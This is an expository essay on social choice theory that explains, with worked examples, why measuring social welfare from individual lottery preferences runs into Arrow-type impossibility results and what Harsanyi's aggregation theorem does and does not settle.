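# Measuring social welfare from individual preferences alone: axioms, impossibility results and comparison across contexts

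## What would it take to measure welfare from preferences alone?

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a judgement for the group. It took its modern form in the 1950s, chiefly through the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Harsanyi, and most of its results concern rules for ranking outcomes from better to worse for the group. A ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. If a town builds the second-best of five possible bridges, its residents would need a numerical measure to know how much they have lost, or whether they lost more than a neighbouring town that put its school in the wrong place.

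Many fields measure welfare by something other than preferences. Engineers count minutes of travel, and health economists count years of life. Measuring welfare is harder when the only facts available are how each person ranks the possible outcomes and gambles over them. Can these rankings alone determine a number for social welfare that does more than order the outcomes, contains no arbitrary constant, and keeps its meaning from one set of outcomes to another? Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, derive such a number from six axioms, which are conditions they think any acceptable measure should satisfy. Much of the earlier literature gives reasons to doubt that one could exist.

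### From preferences to utilities

A group of two people, Ann and Bob, will get one of three alternatives, A, B or C. A lottery is a probability distribution over these alternatives, such as a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B. A sure outcome is also a lottery, in which one alternative has a 100 percent chance.

Preferences over lotteries reveal more than a ranking of outcomes does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble on the other two cities, and adjust the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75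 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This equals the gamble's expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this procedure works for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness). If lottery A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the person prefers (independence). Anyone with such preferences, called vNM preferences, has a utility function, which assigns numbers to alternatives so that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

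Here are utilities for Ann and Bob, with their sums:

| Alternative | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 30 | 36 |

Ann likes A best and B least, and C is as good for her as a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B, since 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Bob's order is the reverse, and C is as good for him as an even chance of A or B, since 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30. The six numbers contain no information about Ann and Bob beyond these two rankings and two probabilities.

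The zero and unit of the utility scale are conventions. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way and so preserves the order of lotteries. Conversely, if u and u′ both represent the same vNM preferences, then u′ = a·u + b for some positive a and some b. The traveller's utilities could just as well be 1, 4 and 5, because 4 is still three quarters of the way from 1 to 5.

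This freedom is harmless for one person but causes serious problems when we add up two people's utilities. The raw sums are 30 for A, 40 for B and 36 for C, so B is best. If we halve Bob's utilities to 10 for A, 20 for B and 15 for C, he still ranks every lottery as before, but the sums become 20, 20 and 21, so C is best. The best option for the group has changed even though Ann's and Bob's preferences have not.

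The sum lacks an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's gain or level of welfare is greater than another's. Preferences do not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers might rank every lottery over the three cities identically, even though one loves Cardiff and the other thinks it merely the least bad of the three.

Economists have looked for a common unit elsewhere in behaviour, and d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, reviews several attempts. One counts the steps of preference that a person can tell apart between two alternatives and treats each step as the same size for everybody. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected with an example that has two voters, two candidates and 98 other people who are not standing. The first voter ranks all hundred people, with one candidate at the top and the other at the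 bottom, so 99 steps separate the candidates. The second voter prefers the other candidate but cares about a single issue and sorts everyone into those for it and those against, so one step separates the candidates. Counting steps lets the first voter decide the election, but there is no reason to think that this voter feels more strongly, since he or she may only pay more attention to politics.

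### Driving time as a model

When welfare is measured in minutes of travel time, we can calculate how far an outcome falls short of the optimum. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) studies networks in which every driver takes the quickest route available, given the traffic. In the simplest case, two roads join the same two points. The upper road always takes 1 minute, and the lower road takes x minutes when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The lower road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends 1 minute. If half the drivers took the upper road instead, they would still spend 1 minute, but the other half would spend only half a minute. The average would fall to 3/4 of a minute, the lowest possible. The average travel time under selfish routing is therefore 4/3 of the optimum, and Roughgarden and Tardos proved that this ratio is never higher in any network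 where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic. Without linearity, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the lower road takes x to the power p minutes, the selfish average is still 1 minute, while the optimal average falls towards 0 as p grows.

Gonczarowski and Segev identify properties that make the 4/3 figure useful, then require them of any welfare number. They state these properties for a context, which consists of a set of alternatives, a group of people, and those people's vNM preferences over lotteries on the alternatives. For example, each network with its drivers is a separate context.

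The number should aggregate people's outcomes, so that a worse total means a worse outcome for the group. Minutes do this because every driver's loss is already in the same unit. Differences within a context should also be meaningful, so that five extra minutes of total driving are the same loss whichever two traffic patterns are compared. Finally, the number should allow comparison between contexts. If total driving time is 4/3 of the optimum in each of two cities, the failures are equally large, provided that one accepts zero minutes as a natural starting point and the optimum as a fair divisor.

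Adding up minutes across people assumes that a minute is the same loss for a bored commuter as for a patient on the way to hospital. This judgement is made in advance, and the preferences of the two people do not settle whether it is right.

Without that judgement, each property has to be established separately, because a method that has one may lack the next. Suppose the group agrees to rank A, B and C by their raw sums, 30, 40 and 36. The squares of the sums, 900, 1,600 and 1,296, give the same ranking. But the step from A to C is 1.5 times the step from C to B on the sums (6 against 4) and only about 1.3 times on the squares (396 against 304), so a ranking does not determine the differences. Differences within each context also do not determine the comparison between contexts. Dividing any measure of loss by the number of alternatives in each context would leave relative losses within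 a context unchanged, but the context with the larger loss might become the one with the smaller.

### Units, zeros and scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard vocabulary for such problems in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He classified scales by the changes one can make to their numbers while keeping them valid as measurements. Three of his types matter here.

| Scale | Harmless changes | Examples | What stays true |
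|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal: ranking only | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | One value is above another |
| Interval: fixed up to unit and zero | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit, calendar dates | One gap is twice another |
| Ratio: fixed up to unit | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time | One value is twice another |

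Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call a numerical statement meaningful if its truth does not depend on which of the permitted versions of the scale one uses. For example, if one day is 100 degrees Fahrenheit and the next is 110, the ratio is 1.10. In centigrade the same two days measure 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so "ten percent hotter" is true in Fahrenheit but false in centigrade. Ratios of temperature differences are meaningful because they are the same on both scales. Suppes and Zinnes place utility derived from lotteries on an interval scale, like temperature and dates.

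Driving times are on a ratio scale because they have a true zero, but a driver's utility is not, even if the driver cares only about expected minutes. Minus the number of minutes represents those preferences, and so does 10 minus the number of minutes. On the second version, the selfish outcome on the two roads gives an average utility of 9 and the optimum gives 9.25, so selfish driving achieves 97 percent of the best possible welfare. If 1.1 replaces 10, the averages are 0.1 and 0.35, and selfish driving achieves only 29 percent, although the roads and drivers are the same.

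For this reason, a claim that some alternative comes "within 10 percent of the best" fails whenever it rests on utilities whose zero point can be moved. In the raw sums for Ann and Bob, C has 36 and B has 40, a ratio of 0.90. Adding 100 to each of Ann's numbers makes the sums 136 and 140, a ratio of 0.97. Subtracting 30 from each of Bob's original numbers instead makes them 6 and 10, a ratio of 0.60. Such shifts can produce any ratio below 1.

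Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities never alters the ranking, however. B stays ahead of C by 4 points and ahead of A by 10. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) explain in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that ranking by total utility needs a common unit across people, so that any rescaling multiplies everyone's utilities by the same factor, but each person's zero may sit anywhere. Writers concerned only with rankings could therefore ignore the zero and worry about the unit, whereas a bound such as 4/3 needs both.

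When we measure losses from the best alternative, the losses of 4 for C and 10 for A contain no arbitrary constant, and a loss of zero means that the group could do no better. The unit is still arbitrary. Halving Bob's numbers changes the losses to 0 for C and 1 for each of the other alternatives. A loss of 4 in this context is also not evidently related to a loss of 4 among other people choosing between other things. We want a measure that is unique up to scale, meaning that it is fixed except for one positive multiple that applies to every context at once. Ratios would then be meaningful everywhere, and the zero could not move.

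The word "ordinal" has two uses in this literature. For many economists and philosophers, an ordinal utility function records only the ranking of sure alternatives, and the richer kind that comes from lotteries is "cardinal". Some therefore call vNM preferences "cardinal preferences". Gonczarowski and Segev call the same preferences ordinal, because any utility function for them captures no more than an order over lotteries. Their usage is better for this question. If Ann places C three fifths of the way from B to A, that is ordinal information in their sense, because it only restates her indifference between C and a lottery that gives A with probability three fifths and B otherwise. "Cardinal" can then be reserved for measures whose differences or ratios carry meaning beyond the ranking they imply.

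### What preferences settle without a common unit

Some judgements about a group need no comparison between people. An even chance of A or B is worth 5 to Ann and 30 to Bob, while C is worth 6 to Ann and 30 to Bob, so C is better for Ann and just as good for Bob. Any lottery that leaves some chance of both A and B can be improved in the same way, because moving equal amounts of probability from A and B to C makes Ann better off and leaves Bob equally well off. The remaining lotteries form the Pareto frontier, the set of lotteries that cannot be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off. In this example, the frontier consists of A, B, C, the mixtures of A with C, and the mixtures of C with B.

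An alternative off the frontier is dominated, meaning that some lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Sometimes only a lottery over several alternatives dominates it. For example, none of A, B and C alone dominates a fourth alternative worth 3 to Ann and 33 to Bob, since each is worse for one of the two people. An even chance of B and C does, because it is worth 3 to Ann and 35 to Bob. Dominance doesn't depend on the units or zeros of the utility scales, because it uses only each person's own ranking of lotteries.

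Dominance cannot narrow the choice between A, B and C, and which of them has the highest total depends on the arbitrary unit. Suppose one point of Ann's utility counts for r points of Bob's. Then B has the highest total when r is below 5/3, C when it is between 5/3 and 5/2, and A when it is above 5/2. The raw numbers correspond to r = 1, and halving Bob's utilities amounts to r = 2. Gonczarowski and Segev use the general result, a standard theorem that the frontier contains exactly those outcomes that maximise the sum of utilities for some choice of utility functions. Narrowing the choice further requires a rule that fixes r and a reason to prefer that rule to others. One familiar rule sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1.

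## Why does Arrow's impossibility survive when preferences cover lotteries?

Dominance leaves the exchange rate r between Ann's utility and Bob's open. A rule that fixes r from preferences alone ought to meet some standards of fairness and consistency, and the best-known result about such standards is the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that take everyone's ranking of the alternatives and return one complete and transitive ranking for society. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, states the theorem for a finite number of people and at least three alternatives, with four conditions:

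- Universal domain: the rule returns a social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one alternative to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), in its pairwise version: society's ranking of two alternatives depends only on how individuals rank those two.

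Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair of alternatives, for instance, meets the last three but does not always produce a ranking. Suppose one voter ranks the alternatives A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

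Some of these voters may care a great deal about one comparison and hardly at all about another. Arrow excluded such information on principle, assuming, in words that Pearce quotes, that "utility is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". His impossibility remains even when preferences cover lotteries, as the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1967. Such preferences reveal intensity as well as order, which might seem to let a rule weigh strong preferences against weak ones and so break the circle.

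### Two alternatives reveal no intensity

Everyone who prefers A to B ranks the lotteries over just these two alternatives by the probability of A, whether the difference is trivial to them or a matter of life and death. Utilities of 10 for A and 0 for B produce the same ranking as utilities of 10 and 9.99. So there are only three possible vNM preferences over these lotteries: for A, for B, or indifferent.

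Preferences over lotteries reveal intensity only when they involve at least three alternatives. If Ann is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B, then the step from B to C is larger for her than the step from C to A. Pairwise IIA, however, requires society to rank A and B without using any preferences that involve C, and to treat every other pair the same way. Society therefore cannot use what the lotteries reveal about intensity.

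A simplified version of a standard proof, for two people and three alternatives, makes the consequence concrete. It replaces non-dictatorship with a stronger condition, anonymity, under which society's ranking stays the same when people exchange preferences. Suppose that Ann prefers A to B, Bob prefers B to A, and society ranks A at least as high as B. By pairwise IIA, society must do so whenever Ann and Bob disagree in this way, whatever they think of C. Now let their rankings vary:

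| Ann's ranking | Bob's ranking | What determines society's ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | A is at least as high as B by assumption, and both people prefer B to C | A above C |
| B, A, C | C, B, A | Both people prefer B to A, and A is above C by the previous row | B above C |
| B, C, A | C, A, B | B is above C by the previous row, and both people prefer C to A | B above A |

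In each row, Ann and Bob disagree about the pair in the last column. Pairwise IIA extends the result to every case in which they disagree in the same way, and anonymity extends it to the cases in which their preferences over that pair are swapped. The last row therefore implies that society must rank B above A when Ann prefers A and Bob prefers B, which contradicts the assumption that it ranks A above B. If we instead assume that society ranks B above A, the same steps lead to a contradiction after we swap Ann with Bob and A with B.

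Every ranking in the table is compatible with many vNM preferences, and the argument works for all of them. Ann could be nearly indifferent between A and B in one row and have a strong preference between them in the next without affecting any step.

### The theorems for lottery preferences

Amartya Sen proved the first general result of this kind in 1970. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) sets out his reasoning and the theorems that followed. Sen's rules take utility functions as inputs instead of rankings, so his version of IIA is weaker. It requires society to rank two alternatives the same way in two situations only if everyone's utilities for them are the same in both. Adding up raw utilities satisfies this condition. Sen combined this version of IIA with a requirement that society's ranking stay the same when any one person's utility scale gets a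 new zero or unit.

Together the two conditions are as strong as pairwise IIA. Suppose Ann's utilities for A and B are 10 and 0 in one situation, and 7 and 6 in another. Subtracting 6 from the second pair and multiplying by 10 gives 10 and 0. This rescaling must not change society's ranking, so society has to treat the two situations alike when it ranks A and B. Rescaling can turn any pair of utilities into any other pair in the same order. Society's ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on how each person orders them, so Arrow's theorem applies.

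Sen allowed every utility function on the set of alternatives. When the alternatives are lotteries, vNM preferences rule out many of these functions, since the utility of an even chance of A or B must lie halfway between the utilities of A and B. An impossibility proved for all utility functions need not hold for this smaller set. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved that it does hold for vNM utilities, provided that the lotteries cover at least three outcomes. The proof uses the strong Pareto condition, which requires society to rank one lottery at least as high as another if everyone does, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers it.

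In this setting IIA covers every pair of lotteries, and one may doubt whether it should, since a group that can choose between two lotteries can usually also choose a mixture of them. Brandl and Brandt therefore regard conditions on whole sets of lotteries as more natural. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, used such a condition to prove Samuelson's conjecture. It requires that, for any subset of the sure alternatives, society's preferences over lotteries on the subset depend only on individuals' preferences over the same lotteries, so intensity can count when the subset has three or more alternatives.

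Schmeidler and Kalai also weakened two of the other conditions. Their Pareto condition covers only sure alternatives, and someone counts as a dictator only if society's preferences over lotteries always coincide with that person's. But they require society's preferences to be vNM preferences, at least four alternatives, and a continuous rule, meaning that small changes in individual preferences never make society's preferences jump. Schmeidler and Kalai claimed that the conjecture fails without continuity, but Hylland (1980), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, a comment on their paper, pointed out that the assumption is unnecessary. Brandl and Brandt treat the strengthened theorem as settled.

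Four alternatives are necessary because, with only three, IIA has an effect only on pairs, and preferences over lotteries on a pair contain no information about intensity. Society could then rank the three sure alternatives as Ann does, yet let Bob influence how close the middle one comes to the best. This would not violate IIA, and Ann would not be a dictator in the sense of Schmeidler and Kalai. With a fourth alternative, IIA also constrains society's preferences over lotteries on each set of three.

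Dhillon and Mertens (1997), in *An impossibility theorem with von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences*, derived an impossibility from Pareto and an analogue of the economist Eric Maskin's monotonicity condition. The original condition applies to rules that select an outcome, and requires that a selected outcome stay selected as long as it does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. Dhillon and Mertens also identified how far one must weaken the analogue to escape the impossibility.

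In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Graciela Chichilnisky (1983) proved an impossibility theorem that does not assume IIA. She showed that when the number of alternatives is finite and at least three, no rule can be continuous and anonymous and also respect unanimity. Respecting unanimity means that if all individuals have identical preferences over everything, society shares those preferences. This is weaker than Pareto, which also applies when people agree about only a single pair.

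Her proof depends on the fact that vNM preferences over three alternatives, leaving aside complete indifference, form a closed loop. She sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, so any such preference becomes a triple such as (1, 0.6, 0). Raising the middle value to 1 gives (1, 1, 0), and then lowering the first value to 0 gives (0, 1, 0). Continuing in this way leads through all six possible orders and back to the start.

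Suppose Ann and Bob always agree, and their preferences change gradually until they have gone once round the loop. Because the rule respects unanimity, society goes round once too. Because the rule is continuous, society must make the same total number of circuits if Ann goes round while Bob stays put, and Bob goes round afterwards. By anonymity, Ann's circuit and Bob's circuit each take society round the same number of times, so the total is even and cannot be one. With more alternatives, the loop becomes a higher-dimensional sphere, and a similar obstacle arises.

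This theorem matters less in practice than the others. Take the rule that adds up utilities on the scale from 0 to 1, and let Ann's utilities be (1, 0.5, 0) and Bob's (0, 0.5, 1). The sums are 1, 1 and 1, so society is indifferent. If Bob's middle value rises to 0.51, society strictly prefers the middle alternative, and if it falls to 0.49, society ranks that alternative last. The middle sum changes by only 0.01 either way, but Chichilnisky's definition makes this a large jump because it stretches society's preferences to the full scale from 0 to 1, however small the differences in the sums. The rule is discontinuous only where all the sums are equal, and a numerical measure of welfare need not jump there. Using such a measure does not remove the conflict with pairwise IIA.

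### Infeasible alternatives and feasible ones

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) separates two restrictions that Arrow combined. Both concern the menu, which contains the conceivable alternatives that are currently feasible. Under the paper's version of IIA, society's ranking of the menu may not depend on anyone's preferences over alternatives outside it. Under menu independence, removing alternatives from the menu does not change how society ranks the rest. Arrow stated the first restriction explicitly and assumed the second by having society choose from every menu according to a single ranking.

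Menu independence and IIA together imply the pairwise condition. To compare X with Y, menu independence allows society to reduce the menu to X and Y, and IIA then rules out using preferences over anything else. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can satisfy both restrictions if it also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and gives society vNM preferences.

Brandl and Brandt use a numerical example to show that relative utilitarianism breaks IIA. Ann's utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0, and Bob's are 1/3, 1 and 0. Only X and Y are feasible. Suppose a rule scales each person's utilities over all possible alternatives, so that their worst is 0 and their best is 1, and then adds them. X gets a total of 4/3 and Y gets 1. If Ann's utility for Y were 1/2 instead of 0, Y would win by 3/2 to 4/3, although Ann would still prefer X to Y. This rule breaks IIA because the infeasible Z affects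 the result.

A rule could instead scale utilities over the menu. With only X and Y on the menu, each person gives 1 to one alternative and 0 to the other, so there is a tie whatever Ann thinks of Z. This satisfies IIA. But if Z becomes feasible, the totals for X and Y return to 4/3 and 1 and X moves ahead, even though Z is worst for Bob and no better than Y for Ann. The rule therefore breaks menu independence. Peitler and Schlag show that weakening either restriction is enough to make a reasonable rule possible, but Sen showed in 1993 that dropping menu independence while keeping the pairwise condition is not enough.

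#### The case against ignoring infeasible alternatives

Pearce imagines deciding between two alternatives for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, which seems to favour x. Then a messenger adds that the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. No child's ranking has changed, but almost anyone would now choose y.

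IIA holds automatically in this story because there are only two alternatives. Pearce challenges the more basic assumption that rankings contain everything relevant to welfare. Peitler and Schlag use the example to argue against IIA by adding four infeasible alternatives, in each of which one of the first four children dies and all the others get 1,001 toys. Suppose that none of the children would accept more than a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to gain the extra toy. On a scale where death is 0 and 1,001 toys is 1, moving from x to y then lowers the utility of each of the first four children by at most 0.001 and raises the fifth's by at least 0.999. Preferences over lotteries now contain the information that decided the case, but only through the infeasible alternatives, which IIA excludes from consideration.

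The example shows that infeasible alternatives can be informative, but comparing the children also requires assuming that death is about equally bad for each of them. Pearce concedes that the fifth child might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death. He treats preferences as evidence about what each alternative would be like for a person, and he thinks a sympathetic observer should use all the available evidence, including how people rank other alternatives. He concludes that a rational observer would violate IIA.

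Sen is more cautious about such evidence, in a passage that Pearce quotes. If many alternatives lie between x and y in someone's ranking, the gap between x and y may be large, but many alternatives can also fall within a small interval, and a large interval can be empty. Lotteries remove part of this difficulty, because probabilities measure the gap without counting the alternatives inside it, but the measure still depends on the ends of the scale. If one adds a conceivable outcome that is far worse than death for the fifth child alone, the differences between her other outcomes all shrink relative to those of her classmates.

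Somebody therefore has to decide which alternatives count as possible, and that decision can change the result. Peitler and Schlag raise this objection to a related method in which society's preferences may depend on a separately specified set of relevant outcomes. Without further restrictions, they argue, a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing a convenient set, a manipulation that IIA prevents.

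#### The case against ignoring feasible alternatives

The argument against menu independence comes from an example of Sen's. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing, out of politeness. With two apples left, the guest would have taken one. Adding the second apple to the menu reverses the guest's preference between taking the first apple and taking nothing, yet the guest is not irrational. Peitler and Schlag suggest that judgements of fairness may likewise depend on what else the group could have done.

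One can reply that the example describes the outcomes too coarsely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, and if they count as different alternatives, the guest's preferences are consistent. The reply is less convincing for social choices in which the size of a concession depends on what was available. A worker who accepts half of the best feasible wage concedes more than one who accepts the same wage when nothing higher was feasible, even if nothing else differs. But letting the available options matter has an awkward result in the X, Y and Z example, where adding an alternative that no sensible group would pick breaks a tie between two others.

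### Domains on which the conflict disappears

Arrow kept Pareto, non-dictatorship and IIA and proposed to limit the preferences that a rule must handle. For vNM preferences, Brandl and Brandt show that an anonymous rule can satisfy IIA and strong Pareto only if each person assigns utility 1 to some alternatives and 0 to the rest. The rule then amounts to approval voting, which ranks each alternative by the number of people who give it utility 1. IIA discards no information about intermediate utilities in this case because nobody has any.

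Brandl and Brandt find a larger domain by giving up the vNM axioms. In this domain, a person prefers one lottery to another if, when both are drawn independently, the first is more likely to produce the better outcome. A person's ranking of the sure alternatives therefore determines all their preferences over lotteries. Under some conditions on how varied preferences are, and with at least five alternatives, they prove that this is the largest domain on which an anonymous rule can satisfy Pareto and IIA, and that there is exactly one such rule.

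In one example, 100 delegates must choose between four budget proposals. Of the delegates, 25 rank them A, B, C, D, 20 rank them B, A, C, D, 45 rank them C, A, D, B, and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. Majorities prefer A to B by 70 to 30, B to C by 55 to 45, and C to A by 55 to 45, which forms a cycle. The rule compares two mixtures by adding up the majority margins between their proposals, weighted by the proposals' shares in each mixture. It selects a budget that is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, because no other mixture beats it.

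The drawback is that individual preferences over lotteries can be circular. Suppose someone ranks four alternatives a, b, c, d from best to worst, and prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give the better outcome. This person prefers c for certain to a 2/5 chance of a and a 3/5 chance of d, because c is better with probability 3/5. They prefer that gamble to a 3/5 chance of b and a 2/5 chance of d, because it gives the better outcome with probability 10/25 and the worse one with probability 9/25. But they also prefer the gamble on b and d to c for certain, because it gives the better outcome with probability 3/5. As Brandl and Brandt acknowledge, such preferences can't reflect how strongly a person prefers one sure alternative to another. Their result is a good solution for combining rankings, but it excludes the information about intensity that made lotteries attractive.

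Maya Eden's *Aggregating Welfare Gains* (2020) relaxes IIA in a way that keeps some measure of intensity, though it considers preferences over bundles of goods instead of lotteries. Its axiom, the independence of irrelevant variations, allows society's comparison of two distributions of goods to depend only on the distributions themselves and on each person's welfare gain from the change. One measure of this gain, due to the economist Robert Lucas, is the percentage by which all of a person's consumption before the change would have to rise to make that person as well off as after it.

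Eden adds strong Pareto and a weak form of anonymity, by which society is indifferent when two people with the same preferences swap bundles. No social preference satisfies all the conditions if people may have any continuous preferences under which more goods are better. With Lucas's measure, exactly one does if multiplying two bundles by the same factor never changes which of them a person prefers. Society then approves a change if the product of everyone's growth factors exceeds 1. For example, it approves a 20 percent gain for Ann and a 10 percent loss for Bob, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, but is indifferent to a 25 percent gain and a 20 percent loss, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

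The result depends on how one measures the gains, however, because the measure determines how much one person's gain counts against another's. In another of Eden's examples, people differ in how much they value leisure relative to consumption. Those who value leisure more receive greater weight if an economist measures gains by proportional increases in consumption than if the economist uses proportional increases in leisure.

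### What a welfare number must give up

A welfare measure assigns a number to every alternative, so its social ranking must be complete and transitive. If it also accepts all vNM preferences, treats people alike and respects Pareto, it must violate pairwise IIA, which means that society's ranking of A against B will sometimes depend on people's preferences about C.

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens by quoting the conclusion that, if comparisons between people are to be based on their preferences, "then the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated". Lotteries over A and B alone show only which of the two someone prefers. Only a third alternative can reveal how strongly they prefer it, so any rule that uses intensity has to let third alternatives count.

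We must still choose which other alternatives can affect the social ranking. If a rule uses infeasible alternatives, its results depend on a list of what is conceivable, and if it uses only the menu, its results may change when the menu does. Influence from a dominated alternative, like Z in the example of X and Y, is the hardest to defend. Gonczarowski and Segev keep an axiom they call independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is weaker than the pairwise version, so some other alternatives can still set the scale for measuring each person's losses.

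## What follows if society's ranking must also obey the lottery axioms?

Pairwise IIA restricts how society's ranking may change when people's preferences change. We can also hold everyone's preferences fixed and ask which social preferences are acceptable. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked this about a society that, like its members, has vNM preferences over lotteries. He concluded that such a society must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

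### The aggregation theorem

The theorem has three premises. Each person has vNM preferences over the lotteries on some set of alternatives. Society, or an observer who judges on its behalf, also has vNM preferences over these lotteries. Finally, society respects Pareto indifference, which means that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Now pick any vNM utility functions u₁, …, uₙ for the individuals and W for society. There are then numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

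W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

Mathematicians call a function of this form affine. Pareto indifference alone allows weights of zero or below, so society could count Ann's gains as losses. If society also satisfies strong Pareto, we can choose weights that are all positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Harsanyi relied on the indifference version and suggested the stronger one in a footnote. The theorem is correct and now has several proofs, though his original proof was faulty according to Coulhon and Mongin (1989) in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*.

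The usual argument begins with two lotteries, p and q, where each person's expected utility is the same under p as under q. Everyone is indifferent between them, so society is too, and W(p) = W(q). W therefore depends only on individuals' expected utilities. For Ann and Bob, W(p) = F(u_Ann(p), u_Bob(p)) for some function F.

An even chance of two lotteries gives each person the average of their expected utilities from the two, so the mixture's list of utilities lies halfway between the two original lists. Society's utility for the mixture is also the average of its utilities for the two lotteries, because society has vNM preferences. F at the halfway point is therefore the average of its values at the two ends, and other proportions give the corresponding weighted averages. Only an affine function has this property, so F must rise at a constant rate as Ann's or Bob's utility rises, and these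 rates are the weights.

Adding D, the dominated alternative worth 3 to Ann and 33 to Bob, shows how the premises work. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of D and a 1/3 chance of C is worth 4 to Ann and 32 to Bob. A lottery with a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of B is worth the same to each of them, so society must be indifferent between the two lotteries. If society's utilities for A, B and C are 30, 40 and 36, the lottery over A and B is worth 36 to society. The lottery over C and D must then also be worth 36, so society's utility for D must be 36, the sum of Ann's 3 and Bob's 33.

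Without D, Pareto indifference has no effect in this example. No two different lotteries over A, B and C alone give both people the same expected utilities, so for any vNM preference society might have, some choice of weights reproduces it. Peitler and Schlag note that this happens whenever individual preferences are sufficiently diverse relative to the number of alternatives.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the addition with a fruit example. Ann hopes for an apple and Bob for a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, there is an even chance that both get the fruit they hope for or both get a coconut. In the other, one of them gets the hoped-for fruit and the other gets a coconut, with an even chance of the lucky one being Ann or Bob. Each person faces the same odds in both lotteries, so society must be indifferent between them. The value of satisfying both plus the value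 of satisfying neither therefore equals the value of satisfying only Ann plus the value of satisfying only Bob. If satisfying neither counts as zero, the value of satisfying both is the sum of the other two.

The conclusion still holds approximately when violations of Pareto stay within a fixed bound. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that society's utility then differs from some weighted sum of individual utilities by at most half that bound.

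### What the weights leave open

The theorem does not fix the exchange rate r, the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's. B is best if the weights are equal, C if Ann's is twice Bob's, and A if it is three times Bob's. All three rankings satisfy every premise, including strong Pareto. The theorem rules out D as the best choice, but dominance alone already does so.

Still, the theorem greatly reduces the number of judgements an observer must make. Suppose the observer is indifferent between A and B. Ann's 10 points must then count for as much as Bob's 20, so her weight is twice his, C is best, and the ranking of every other lottery follows. One more such judgement fixes the weight of each additional person. In this sense the weights reveal how the observer compares people. Karni and Weymark (2024) discuss this reading in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They also state the condition under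 which the weights are unique for given utility functions: for each person, there must be two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. If Ann and Bob had identical preferences, only their combined weight would matter.

Requiring equal weights adds nothing unless something else fixes the utility scales. Doubling Ann's utilities to 20, 0 and 12 changes the weights from 2 and 1 to 1 and 1 but leaves society's preferences unchanged. Every positively weighted sum is therefore also an unweighted sum of some other vNM utilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, report that Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales so that the weights are equal, and they object that no premise of the theorem justifies this. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also concludes that equal weights require scales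 with an independent meaning. The best-known proposals for fixing the scales use each person's best and worst alternatives.

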